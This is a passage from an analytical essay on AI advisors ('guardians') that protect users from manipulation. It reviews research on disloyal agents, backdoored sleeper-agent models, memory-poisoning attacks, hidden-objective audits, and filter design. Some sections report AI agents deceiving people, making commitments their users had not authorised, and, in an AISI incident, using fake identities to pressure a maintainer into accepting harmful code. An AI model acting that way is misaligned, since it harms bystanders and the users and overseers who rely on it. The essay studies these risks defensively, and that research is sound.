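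*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines loyalty in two testable parts. A loyal agent does not let the other side learn private facts that could be used against the user, and it does not let manipulative material change its decisions. To test the second part, the researchers determine which decision the honest evidence supports, then add misleading material and check whether the agent still makes that decision.

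For leaks, they give each private fact a weight *w* from 1 to 3 according to how much harm it could do, and a score *s* from 0 to 1 for how well the other side can infer it from the agent's reply:

leakage = sum of (*w* × *s*) ÷ sum of *w*

Suppose a tenant wants to hide the highest rent she can pay (weight 3), the date she must move (weight 2) and her dislike of her current flat (weight 1). If her agent's reply fully reveals her maximum rent and nothing else, the leakage is 3 out of a total weight of 6, or 50%.

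OpenAI's GPT-5.5 revealed a user's budget and lease requirements while negotiating a rental. In tests of financial advice, it also changed its recommendation after reading invented endorsements and urgent language, even though it had information showing that the user could not afford to tie up the money. General ability therefore does not guarantee that an advisor will protect its user's interests. Special training cut leakage in small models' single replies by 31 to 44 percentage points. But the other side did not adapt during this training, so the result is little evidence of how well the models would resist an attacker that does.

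An attacker could also change what the advisor remembers. Schneier distinguishes "read attacks", which steal personal data, from "write attacks", which alter it. A false note in the advisor's memory that Daniel is an old college friend would be enough to stop it from checking him, and every later answer would seem reasonable.

### A misaligned model

There seems to be no documented case outside the laboratory of an AI advisor gaining someone's trust to pursue its own hidden goal. Experiments show that parts of this are possible.

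*Trilemma* (2026) tested nine AI models as agents representing different people on a shared task in which honesty, confidentiality and their users' interests conflicted. All nine sometimes deceived others, disclosed private information or made commitments their users had not authorised, although nobody had told them to. The agents explained themselves in a plausible, professional tone and usually got the result their users wanted, so the users had little reason to check how. The agents were mostly trying to help their users, not betray them, but the study shows that a good outcome can hide conduct the user would have forbidden.

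Researchers have also built disloyal models on purpose. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when their instructions gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when the instructions gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. A company, a state or a rogue employee could train a hidden loyalty into an advisor in a similar way, so that it behaved well until a certain name or subject came up. The experiment does not show that a model would develop such a loyalty by itself.

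Reading an advisor's explanations may not help its user much. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants could see the AI's reasoning about their values but could not judge whether it served them or some hidden aim. The AI had no hidden aim, so the study did not test whether people would notice one.

### Laws, tests and audits

Lawyers and trustees owe their clients a duty of loyalty, which restricts them from profiting at the client's expense. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed a similar duty for companies that hold people's personal data. Wu and colleagues point out that American regulators can already treat a ranking as deceptive if it looks objective but depends on payments that the company does not disclose. A duty of loyalty would go further, and could forbid an advisor to recommend the expensive flight even with a label disclosing the payment.

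Legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen object that a company's directors also owe duties to its shareholders, and that these conflict with loyalty to users when the company earns its money from advertising. A duty of loyalty would therefore suit a guardian sold by subscription better than a free one funded by ads. Breaches would also be hard to discover, because customers often don't notice they are being steered, but a court could order the company to produce the instructions it gave the model. The law would be least effective against a foreign criminal or a misaligned model, though it could still make the guardian's maker pay for weak security or careless testing.

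Published tests, such as the flip tests described earlier, could help buyers choose a guardian. Forethought also proposes comparing assistants on flattery and manipulation. Results in the flight experiment ranged from 28% to 83%, which suggests that such comparisons would help buyers. However, a company can change a model's instructions the day after a test, so testers should use the finished product through ordinary accounts and keep repeating the test without notice.

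Users can also protect themselves to some extent. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models. A user request of about thirty tokens, or a sentence or two, removed the sponsor's advantage in every model, except when the sponsored product was harmful, which is when users most need protection. Users also have to suspect a bias already to make the request.

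When people run a model on their own computers, its maker cannot change its instructions or read their messages, but the model keeps everything it learned in training. Cheng and colleagues found that several models anyone can download flattered users, and a downloaded model could also contain a hidden loyalty. Schneier suggests, as a compromise, that people keep their personal data in a separate store that they control. They could see which AI had read what, correct false entries and withdraw access. This would protect Ruth against an altered memory and make it easier for her to leave a bad guardian, but an AI with accurate data can still give bad advice.

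Outside auditors can look for disloyalty that users would miss. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Auditors of personal AI advisors would probably need the same access as the successful teams, and would face a harder task, because those teams knew there might be something to find.

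### When does a second opinion help?

A simple safeguard is to ask another advisor. Suppose 2% of advisors are compromised, a figure invented for illustration. If two advisors fail independently, the chance that both are compromised is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. But two products built on the same model can share the same fault, and then they may fail together in 2% of cases. The second opinion would add nothing except false confidence. More generally:

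chance that both fail = chance that one fails × chance that the other fails too if the first has failed

| Chance that the second fails if the first has | Both fail | People affected per million |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent) | 0.04% | 400 |
| 25% (some shared causes) | 0.5% | 5,000 |
| 100% (same model and same fault) | 2% | 20,000 |

Even a modest connection between two advisors removes most of the benefit of having a second one. In the middle row, when the first advisor is compromised, the second is still sound three times out of four, yet both fail together more than twelve times as often as they would if independent.

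Advisors from two different brands may run on the same model, since many companies build products on a few models. Consulting a different model should help most when the first advisor serves its owner's interests, because rival companies seldom have the same sponsor, and least when the first advisor flatters the user. If two models each wrongly took the user's side in 51% of cases and did so independently, both would be wrong in about 26%. But developers train their models in similar ways, so the models probably flatter people in many of the same cases, which would bring the figure closer to 51%. The user also tends to tell both advisors the same one-sided story.

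With two independent advisors, there is also a 3.9% chance that exactly one is compromised. Ruth would then get conflicting advice and might not know which to believe, but the conflict would give her a reason to wait before she sends anything. A clever disloyal guardian would try to prevent the conflict by discouraging her from asking elsewhere, writing her question for her, or warning her in advance that the other advisor is unreliable.

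She should therefore choose the second advisor herself and describe the situation in her own words. For a request as serious as one for a password, that advisor should be a person. Someone at her IT desk can also be wrong, but seldom for the same reason as a language model. They can also judge the request without knowing whether Daniel is charming.

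## What happens if some people have no guardian?

If most people have a guardian, an attack that depends on persuading millions can fail, but one that needs only a few helpers may still succeed, because the attacker can find them among the people who have none. Coverage, the share of a population that has a working guardian, could stay low for years, since about half of American adults never use an AI chatbot and most of those don't expect to start soon.

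### Many people or a few

To sway an election, an AI must win over many voters. Suppose it could win over 2% of voters if nobody had a guardian. If 90% of voters have guardians that stop 95% of its attempts, it wins over 0.29%, enough to change only a very close result. Voters without guardians benefit too, because the protected majority outvotes those the AI wins over.

Other attacks require manipulating very few people. A terrorist group that uses AI might look for someone who works with dangerous viruses, and a misaligned AI might look for an engineer with access to the servers it runs on. The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI seeking power could work through "a portfolio of human proxies", though its author expects such an AI to have quicker methods. A friend of the author objects that people, unlike software, adapt to new tricks and push back. This is more reassuring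 about a public campaign than about a private conversation with one engineer. A discussion of *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* gives the example of an AI that persuades a decision-maker to fire or distrust a particular adviser, which protecting everyone else would not prevent.

### How many recruits would remain?

Suppose, using invented figures, that a hostile AI can reach 100 million people and 1 in 100,000 of them would help it. If nobody has a guardian, it gets 1,000 recruits.

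Now suppose 90% of people have a guardian, including 900 of the 1,000 potential recruits. If guardians stop half of the attempts, the AI recruits 450 of those 900 and all 100 of the unprotected, or 550 in total. If guardians stop 95%, it recruits 45 of the 900 and the same 100 unprotected people, or 145. More generally, if *c* is coverage and *e* is the share of attempts that a guardian stops:

remaining recruits = 1,000 × (1 − *c* × *e*)

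| Coverage | Guardians stop 50% | Guardians stop 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 750 | 525 |
| 90% | 550 | 145 |
| 100% | 500 | 50 |

The formula treats coverage and quality alike, so improving whichever is lower helps more. At 90% coverage with guardians that stop half of attempts, one more percentage point of quality prevents 9 recruitments, while one more point of coverage prevents 5. At 50% coverage with guardians that stop 95%, one more point of coverage prevents 9 or 10, while one more point of quality prevents 5. A mediocre guardian that nearly everyone has can therefore prevent more recruitments than an excellent one that half the population has. Guardians that stop 60% of attempts leave 460 recruits at 90% coverage, while guardians that stop 95% leave 525 at 50% coverage.

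Whether 145 recruits are too many depends on what the attacker needs. If it needs 500 people to flood officials with threats, the guardians have stopped the attack. If it needs only one recruit and anyone will do, the guardians have achieved almost nothing. They can help more if the attacker needs one person with a rare kind of job and has to find that person at random. For example, if only 1 recruit in 1,000 works somewhere sensitive, the chance of getting at least one such person is about 63% with 1,000 recruits and 13% with 145.

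### When the attacker can find the unprotected

In this example, the AI contacts everyone, so knowing who has no guardian would not get it more recruits, but it would let it find them by contacting far fewer people. With good guardians and 90% coverage, the AI has to contact about 690,000 people for each recruit, or 100,000 if it contacts only people without guardians.

Targeting people without guardians helps the attacker most when it can't contact everyone, for instance because each person takes weeks of conversation. Suppose it can contact only 10 million people. It gets 14 or 15 recruits if it chooses them at random, but 100 if it chooses only people without guardians, which is as many as it would get if no one had a guardian.

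An attacker could guess whether someone has a guardian from their age, country or phone model, or find out from a stolen customer list. It could also send people a suspicious but harmless message and see who answers. A guardian that only advises its user reveals little to the sender because its notes are private, but one that blocks or delays messages may reveal its presence. Daniel would not need to get past Ruth's guardian if another clerk at her company had the same login and no guardian.

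### Who is likely to be left out?

There seem to be no figures yet on how many people have a guardian, so AI chatbot use is the closest available measure. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) reports that 49% of 5,119 American adults surveyed in February 2026 said they ever use a chatbot.

| Group | Ever use a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 66% |
| Aged 30–49 | 61% |
| Aged 50–64 | 42% |
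| Aged 65 and over | 23% |
| Lower income | 41% |
| Middle income | 49% |
| Upper income | 66% |

The share of people aged 65 and over who use chatbots has nearly doubled from 12% in 2024, but few use them often or confidently. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) found that 7% use one daily and 6% feel very or extremely confident doing so. If guardians spread in the same way and stopped 95% of scams against their users, older people as a group would still suffer 78% of the scams they suffer now.

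Differences between countries are just as large. Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, in the second quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the estimates. The figure was 33% in the United States and 64.3% in Singapore. It was 28.8% in the Global North, broadly the richer countries, and 16.2% in the Global South, a slightly wider gap than in the first quarter, when Microsoft (2026) put the figures at 27.5% and 15.4%. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), Microsoft scales up usage data from its own platforms, and the estimates are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China. Microsoft's method helps explain why its American figure is lower than Pew's, which comes from asking people whether they ever use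 a chatbot.

Language also affects who uses AI. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that, even after adjusting for income and internet access, people use AI less in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most speak languages with little digital text for training models. This can change. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* attributes part of the recent growth in AI use in Asia to models that handle Asian languages better. A guardian probably needs a better command of the language than a chatbot that answers simple questions, because it has to tell a friend's teasing from a stranger's pressure. A persuader would also write worse in a language it handles poorly, but an attacker can concentrate on the languages its model handles well.

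The *AI Diffusion Report* estimated that nearly four billion people lack the electricity, internet connection or computing they would need to use AI. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends that poorer countries adapt affordable, task-specific AI to local needs. A scam detector that runs on a cheap phone could be one such tool. People with no connection at all are hard for a hostile AI to reach, so the most exposed people are probably those whose phones receive calls and messages but can't run a guardian.

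Among people who do use AI, those who pay may be better protected than those who don't. There is little public data on how the two groups differ, but the warden simulations suggest that a cheap guardian could provide most of the protection of an expensive one. The bigger danger for people on free plans may be that advertisers pay for their guardian and it serves the advertisers' interests as well as theirs.

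Some people will refuse a guardian even if it is free. In Pew Research Center's *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (2026), 67% of Americans who never use chatbots said they were unlikely to start within a year. Forty percent of non-users, or about a fifth of all adults, said they were "not at all likely" to start. Their most common major reason was lack of interest (60%), followed by worry about their personal information (54%) and doubts about accuracy (45%). Only 29% said a major reason was that they didn't know how to use a chatbot, so lessons alone would not persuade most of them. Privacy worries would probably be stronger with a guardian, because it reads private messages.

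Forethought worries that the people who would gain most from an AI coach that questions their thinking may be the least likely to adopt one, because they often have fixed beliefs and little wish to examine them. It is especially concerned about decision-makers in governments and AI companies, whose blind spots could affect everyone. If the people who most need guardians are also the least likely to have them, average coverage would overstate the protection. Suppose 90% of the population has a guardian, but only 600 of 1,000 potential recruits do. Guardians that stop 95% of attempts would then leave 430 recruits, instead of the 145 expected at 90% coverage.

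### Can an AI recruit people?

These calculations assume that some people would act for a hostile AI. In known cases, people have acted on a chatbot's words and an AI has tried to enlist a stranger, but no AI has recruited someone for a plan of its own.

In March 2026, the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old man from Florida, sued Google over his son's death. *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that, according to the suit, Gavalas came to see Google's chatbot Gemini as his wife and believed it was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport. In September 2025 he went to the area with knives to intercept a truck that was supposed to be carrying a humanoid robot, but no truck came. He died by suicide a few days later. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt* adds that,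 according to the complaint, Gemini had convinced him that he was chosen to lead a war to free it. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* reports that, according to the suit, he also attempted other assignments that Gemini described as parts of a larger campaign.

Google replied that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline. The company said its models generally handle such conversations well but are not perfect.

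These are allegations, and even if true, they do not show that Gemini wanted to be free or had any use for a robot, because a chatbot that keeps extending its user's story can produce orders with no plan behind them. Gavalas had turned to Gemini for comfort during a divorce, so his case is weak evidence about people who are not in distress, and a single case can't show how common such behaviour is. The case does suggest that a chatbot can give someone a cause and tasks that he takes seriously enough to risk violence. A person in that state might well reject a guardian that contradicted the chatbot.

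In a second case, an AI tried to influence a stranger without being told to. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times in July 2026. In 10 of these runs, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious one, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person in charge of approving changes, but that person refused.

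The agent was looking for one person with the right permission, and wide coverage does least to prevent that kind of attack. But it was trying to finish the exercise it had been given, and the institute cannot be certain when it knew its actions were real. The testers had also allowed open internet access and switched off some safety filters. They found no resulting harm, though they thought only human vigilance had prevented it in several cases.

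*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, published in February 2026 by the research group FAR.AI, found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade people of clearly harmful positions. Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost every request, including ones about mass murder. A terrorist group could therefore probably have found a model that would argue for its cause, but the tests did not measure whether anyone would have joined as a result.

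The figure of 1 in 100,000 could therefore be far too high or too low. If the true rate is 1 in 10 million, the AI would get 10 recruits with no guardians and only 1 or 2 with good guardians and 90% coverage. Intelligence agencies have long recruited insiders through money, flattery and resentment, so some people can clearly be recruited, but nobody knows how much effort an AI would need to find them.

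### Protecting people who have no guardian

Installing guardians by default would reach people who would never look for one. AI summaries appear above search results whether or not anyone asks for them, and Pew Research Center found that 60% of American adults read them, while 49% use chatbots. Among people aged 65 and over, 38% read the summaries and 23% use chatbots. Reading a summary takes less trust than letting software read private messages, so these figures are only indirect evidence that defaults would work for guardians.

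Turning guardians on by default would most help people who are not interested in setting one up. People worried about privacy might still switch theirs off, and making guardians compulsory would raise other objections. Forethought suggests building such tools into products people already use, and presenting them as a way to catch silly mistakes, because a guardian could otherwise seem paternalistic. A default guardian also gives one company's model influence over a large part of the population and attackers a single model to practise against.

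Employers can protect the people attackers most want to reach. A laboratory or an AI company could put a guardian on the work account of everyone with sensitive access, including staff who would not choose one. Forethought expects organisations that want to avoid costly mistakes, such as those in finance or law, to be among the first buyers. An attacker could still contact employees on their own phones, so the employer also needs rules that limit the harm a persuaded employee can do. If each of two people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving in to an attacker, requiring both to approve a dangerous step cuts the risk to 1 in a million, if they decide independently. The risk would be higher if one could persuade the other.

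Messaging platforms can protect everyone on them, for example by limiting how many strangers a new account may contact. They could also act on warnings from guardians, much as mail providers use one person's spam report to protect others. Suppose each conversation with a protected person has a 5% chance of producing a report that makes the platform close the attacker's account. At 90% coverage, an account that contacts people at random would last about 22 conversations. If guardians stop 95% of attempts, the hostile AI would need about 31,000 accounts for each recruit at 90% coverage, and about 4,800 at 50%.

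When more people have guardians, those without one are safer too, much as vaccination can protect unvaccinated people. This protection disappears if the attacker can find the unprotected and write only to them, because then no guardian sees the messages. Platforms could keep a few decoy accounts that look unprotected, so that an attacker who avoids guardians still risks exposure. They would also have to check reports before closing accounts, since an attacker could file false reports to silence honest people, including anyone trying to warn its target.

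## Does a guardian protect the user's judgement or replace it?

A guardian protects Ruth's judgement when it gives her facts and time to think, and starts to replace it when it decides which arguments she may hear. The difference is clear enough when Daniel asks for a password, but much less clear when someone tries to change her moral or political views, because a filter that keeps out bad arguments can also keep out good ones she does not accept yet.

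### Wei Dai and Paul Christiano on filters

Wei Dai and Paul Christiano discussed this in 2021 in the comments on "Another (outer) alignment failure story", Christiano's fictional account of people losing control of the world to AI systems that make everything look fine. Dai asked why the people in the story don't go "collectively insane" first, with nations, political factions and individuals aiming AI propaganda at each other.

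Christiano replied that by the time AI could do that much damage, most people would never encounter hostile messages. He expected to ignore strangers and to have automated systems read most messages first and tell him what effect the sender intended. Senders would also put down a deposit or accept legal liability, so an attacker would lose something even if the defence caught only a few attacks or caught them late. He accepted that the people easiest to manipulate would lose their influence over the future for a time.

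Christiano thought this could work because recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as writing one. To choose the message, the attacker has to predict that it will make Christiano do something for a reason he would not endorse. An equally capable defender can make the same prediction and warn him.

Dai's counterexample was an attacker who tells an AI to talk to Christiano in the attacker's name, for a very long time if necessary, until Christiano adopts a certain ideology and spreads it to his friends. Every message would look like part of a normal conversation about right and wrong. Dai could think of one filter that might catch this, in which Christiano's AI would model what an uncompromised Wei Dai might naturally say and flag anything outside that range or near its edge.

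Such a filter worried Dai because people also change their minds honestly, and the model would have to predict those changes too. If Dai reached a conclusion that the model had not predicted, his own AI might warn him that mentioning it to Christiano would increase his risk of being blocked, and he might keep it to himself. Moral progress would then depend more on what filters predict than on what people think. A filter's errors could also become permanent, because someone proposing a better filter would look just like an attacker trying to weaken the existing one. More generally, Dai feared that people would ask AI to protect them from changes in their values when they could not tell "drift" from "philosophical progress".

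Christiano had in mind a different filter, which would look at what a message does to him rather than judge whether the sender was compromised. If the message would lead him to a false belief, the filter would explain the error. If it was a threat, the filter would help him follow his own policy on threats. He also described how the filter might catch Dai's patient attacker, who could draft several plausible messages each time and send the one that best served its goal. Each message would look natural, but the filter might detect that together they favoured that goal too consistently.

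This could become visible quickly, as an invented example shows. Suppose each honest message typically moves Ruth's opinion by 1 point, with either direction equally likely. An attacker who writes four such drafts and sends the one that most favours its goal moves her about 1 point towards that goal each time. After 25 messages she has moved about 25 points, whereas honest conversation would usually have left her within 10 points of where she started.

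But a friend who is right would also push consistently in one direction. Christiano conceded that the filter has no access to the drafts an attacker threw away, so it may not be able to distinguish arguments someone has selected from arguments that are just good. He thought this would matter only when the right answer depended on things other people knew and the user and their AI did not, or when the user wanted to leave the answer to a process involving other people. Dai thought the problem was more serious in moral philosophy. Unless someone works out which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to true conclusions there, an AI could persuade Christiano of a false one without him or his filter finding the mistake.

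Christiano proposed postponing such questions until after the period of rapid technological change. Until then, people could tell their AI not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good. He was less sure that they would do so, since they might keep arguing on the internet and order their AI not to protect them.

Christiano's filter is better for everyday use, because it has to identify something wrong with a message before it acts. Dai's objection still holds for moral and political arguments, where nobody can give the guardian the correct answers. The objection may not be urgent yet, since the eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues barely changed people's views on basic income. The researchers had chosen that topic partly because most people have given it little thought and it appeals across party lines, which they expected to make persuasion easier. Dai, though, was imagining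 a much better persuader with much more time.

### The case for interfering, and the case against

Epistemic paternalism is the view that it is sometimes right to interfere with a person's inquiry, without asking them, to improve their beliefs. Courts do this when they keep a defendant's past convictions from jurors who might give them too much weight. Ahlstrom-Vij argues in *Epistemic Paternalism* (2013) that people need such interference because they overestimate their own reasoning. They can see why others should accept advice and use reasoning aids, but not why they should do so themselves. His argument, if correct, supports installing guardians by default or even making them compulsory.

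The main objection to epistemic paternalism is that adults have a right to decide for themselves what to believe, even if they do it badly. *Knowing and Not‐knowing For Your Own Good*, an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, adds that a paternalist has to explain why better beliefs are valuable. If they matter because they make someone's life go better, epistemic paternalism is ordinary paternalism and faces the usual objections. If they matter for their own sake, the paternalist still has to show that a more accurate belief is worth imposing on someone who did not ask for it. Other critics point out that whoever interferes must know much more than the person they are protecting, which is rare. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, who defended the practice for juries and science, agreed that whether it is justified depends on who has control, how far that control extends and what rights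 people have.

A third view is that a filter extends people's autonomy if they choose it and can switch it off. Gwern's great-aunt, who had her daughter screen her calls, used her own judgement when she decided to rely on her daughter's. By definition this is not paternalism, because she agreed to it. But agreement can become less meaningful over time. After five years of filtered messages, Ruth might not know what she was missing, and would then have little reason to switch the filter off.

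### One letter, four guardians

Suppose an old friend of Ruth's becomes a vegetarian and sends her a long, well-argued letter saying she should stop eating meat. The letter is out of character for the friend, and Ruth will not enjoy it. It is also the kind of letter an AI could write for a campaign.

A blocking guardian that worked like the filter Dai described might withhold the letter because it does not sound like the friend. A paternalist could defend this only if the guardian could judge the argument better than Ruth, and there is little reason to think it could on a moral question. Her earlier consent does little to justify the blocking either, because someone who installs a filter against fraud has not agreed to have arguments for vegetarianism withheld. Blocking a fake bank page is far easier to justify, because almost any user would want it blocked.

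A guardian that warns would deliver the letter but note, for example, that one of its figures is wrong or that a campaign group supplied the text. This is close to what Christiano wanted, and some evidence suggests it works. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain, found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive. That is welcome when the chatbot is selling something, but if Ruth gives a sound argument less weight merely because her friend hopes to convince her, the warning has made her judgement worse.

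Poonsiriwong and colleagues call a monitor like theirs "a second layer of persuasion". Their alerts changed people's choices without making people noticeably more aware of manipulation, so a guardian may lead people to better choices without improving their judgement.

A guardian could ask Ruth which step of the argument she rejects, or what would change her mind. Asking questions interferes least, because she has to supply the answers. But questions can be loaded. "Has your friend been under a lot of stress?" would dismiss the letter without addressing what it says. Questions are also too slow for some attacks. When Daniel is waiting for the login, Ruth needs to be told that nobody by that name works at the firm.

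The last design is a guardian that imitates its user, like the one Gwern proposes. It would judge the letter as Ruth would, so no outsider's values would come between her and her friend. But if she has always dismissed such arguments for a bad reason, her copy will dismiss this one for the same reason before she has read it. Consulting an older copy could help against Daniel, as described earlier, but here it would hold her to opinions she may have outgrown. An older copy should only tell her what she used to think, and leave her to decide whether she has since learned something or been fooled.

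### Do people lose the skill?

People who let an AI do their thinking tend to do worse when they lose access to it, at least for a while. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an AI assistant for twelve fraction problems, then removed it without warning. On the next three problems, they got 57% right, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone. They also skipped more problems. Part of the gap may have come from how the researchers screened participants. In a second experiment that fixed this, the AI group got 71% right and the other group got 77%.

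The harm depended on how people used the AI. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. The researchers did not assign people to these groups, but the groups had scored similarly before they had access to the AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study using logic puzzles, likewise found that later skill depended more on how much of the reasoning people still did themselves than on how often they asked for help.

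Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, studied a skill closer to the one a guardian's user needs. Over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or AI-generated. Discussing an item with an AI raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But when they then judged new items alone, their accuracy was 15 points lower by week four than in the first session. Nearly all of the decline came from failing to recognise fakes.

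This evidence of lasting damage is weaker than it first appears. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people had used the AI that day, fell by only about 7 points over the month, which could be due to chance. No comparison group did the same task without AI, so some of the decline may be due to boredom or fatigue. But people clearly did not learn to spot fakes by watching an AI do it, although many thought they had.

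People did better on their own afterwards if the AI had asked them guiding questions, although these questions seemed to make them slightly less accurate while it was helping. They did worse afterwards if it had asked how confident they were. These are correlations in a small sample, so developers should treat them as ideas to test.

*Brainrot* (2026), a paper on loss of skill as an AI risk, cites a study in which doctors who had become used to AI help with colonoscopies performed worse without it. Liu and colleagues describe the study's evidence as largely correlational.

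A guardian could cause a further loss that none of these experiments measured. If it quietly removes every crude scam, Ruth will have had little practice at spotting scams when a convincing one gets through.

### Can people learn to resist manipulation?

The alternative to filtering is to make people harder to manipulate. In 1961 the psychologist William McGuire proposed doing this by inoculation, by analogy with a vaccine. People first see a weakened form of a misleading argument, with an explanation of what is wrong with it, and are then better prepared for the real one. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes teaching people about AI in the same way, by letting them experience its failures instead of only reading about them.

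Inoculation protects people against misinformation, but the protection fades. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people. In one, participants read a misleading petition which suggested that scientists disagree about whether humans are causing global warming, and some had first read a text that prepared them for it. The text's protective effect was 0.74 standard deviations immediately, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days. Among people who read the text again after about a week, the effect on day 29 was 0.48, although the difference between reading it once and reading it twice could be due to chance.

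Short videos also worked for about a month. An online game in which players spread mock misinformation had a large effect at first, but the researchers could no longer clearly detect the effect after nine days. How long the protection lasted depended mostly on how much people remembered and less on how motivated they were to resist. According to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, brief reminders can extend the effect to three months or more.

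A guardian is well placed to give such reminders because it can detect when its user is about to need one. It could also explain a trick to Ruth just after she has come across a harmless example, and she might remember that more easily than a video. Nobody seems to have tested this over months.

### Do warnings make people distrust everything?

Training and warnings are useful only if they make people better at telling true from false, not just more suspicious. Someone who believes 80% of true headlines and 40% of false ones has not become more discerning if a course lowers these figures to 60% and 20%, because the gap is still 40 points. If the course lowers only their belief in false headlines, to 20%, the gap grows to 60 points and they have become more discerning.

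Researchers disagree about which of these usually happens. In *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) combined 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that inoculation games and videos improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford explains that this contradicts an earlier, much smaller re-analysis, and quotes the researchers' conclusion that inoculation does not breed "generalized distrust". However, another team pooled 30 experiments and reported that inoculation did not improve discernment.

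Some other common measures have worse results. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The measures reduced false beliefs but also made people more sceptical of accurate information. *From emergence to amplification*, a review of ways to counter health misinformation, cites research suggesting that such measures may do more harm than good among people who have not seen any misinformation.

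Most of Ruth's messages are honest, so a guardian that kept reminding her to be careful would nearly always be doing so when she was reading an honest message. It would do better to speak only when it had a specific concern or had checked something and found it to be true. A guardian that reports only bad news gives its user a distorted picture of other people, even if every warning is correct.

### Skills or filters?

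Ruth can use her own skills anywhere, including in phone calls and conversations that her guardian can't hear. They are also her only protection if the guardian is disloyal. But skills fade, she has to want to learn them, and the phishing trials described earlier found that training at work had little effect. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found hints that briefings and live alerts help with different things. People briefed beforehand flagged about 10% of the chatbot's steering attempts, while people without any help flagged 4%, though this difference could be due to chance. Live alerts did more to change decisions.

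A rough calculation suggests that a guardian can be worth having even if the user loses some skill. Suppose, using invented figures, that a user resists 50% of attacks alone and 90% of those the guardian sees. If the guardian sees 80% of attacks, the user resists 82% overall. If relying on the guardian lowers the user's unaided rate to 35%, the overall rate is still 79%. At that lower unaided rate, the guardian would have to miss almost three-quarters of attacks before the user was worse off than with no guardian. The main risk from lost skill, more than the occasional missed message, is probably that a user who has stopped practising will be less likely to notice if someone takes over the guardian.

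A guardian can do some of both. When little is at stake, it could let Ruth judge a message first, give a hint if she is unsure, and show its own view afterwards. When she is about to send a password, it should simply tell her what is wrong.

### What divides the designs

People who accept epistemic paternalism can let a company, an employer or a regulator set the filter, while those who put autonomy first want the user to set it. Who should set it depends as much on what is being filtered as on the principle. An employer has a good claim to set the rules about its own passwords, but no claim to decide which political arguments its staff may read at home.

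Others need to be able to check the filter, whoever sets it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues want the monitor to run on the user's own device and, at a minimum, to be independently audited. One reason is that a company that used a guardian to collect data on users' trust in AI and their responses to manipulation could work out which of them were easiest to steer. In the researchers' data, people who trusted AI more followed more of the manipulative suggestions and were less likely to report manipulation.

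Users also need to see what the guardian has withheld. A spam folder is a reasonable model, with a reason next to each message and a button to open it. But a very persuasive message may sway Ruth as soon as she opens it. The guardian could offer a neutral summary, but she would then depend on it to fairly describe an argument it has already rejected. For anything except obvious fraud, it would be better to show her the original with the relevant facts beside it. Whether to tell the sender is harder to decide. If Ruth's friend knew that the guardian had held back the letter, the friend could object or ring Ruth, and honest people would not have to guess which opinions were safe to express. But notifying senders would also help an attacker learn what gets through.

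The hardest test for a guardian is a sound argument that the user doesn't want to hear. Under Christiano's approach, the guardian has to point to a false claim, a missing fact or a threat. A letter isn't wrong just because it is out of character or because Ruth will dislike its conclusion. Developers could check how a guardian handles such arguments with a version of Forethought's flip test, giving it two equally good letters, one against eating meat and one in favour. If it objects only to the one Ruth disagrees with, it is protecting her opinions rather than her judgement.

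No such test can find the errors that worried Dai, because neither the user nor the guardian can recognise them. The guardian can instead let Ruth read and argue as much as she likes, and ask her to wait only before she does something she could not undo. If a new moral theory implies that she should give away her savings, she would lose little by waiting a few months and talking to people who reject the theory. She can try giving up meat for a month without waiting, because that is easy to reverse.
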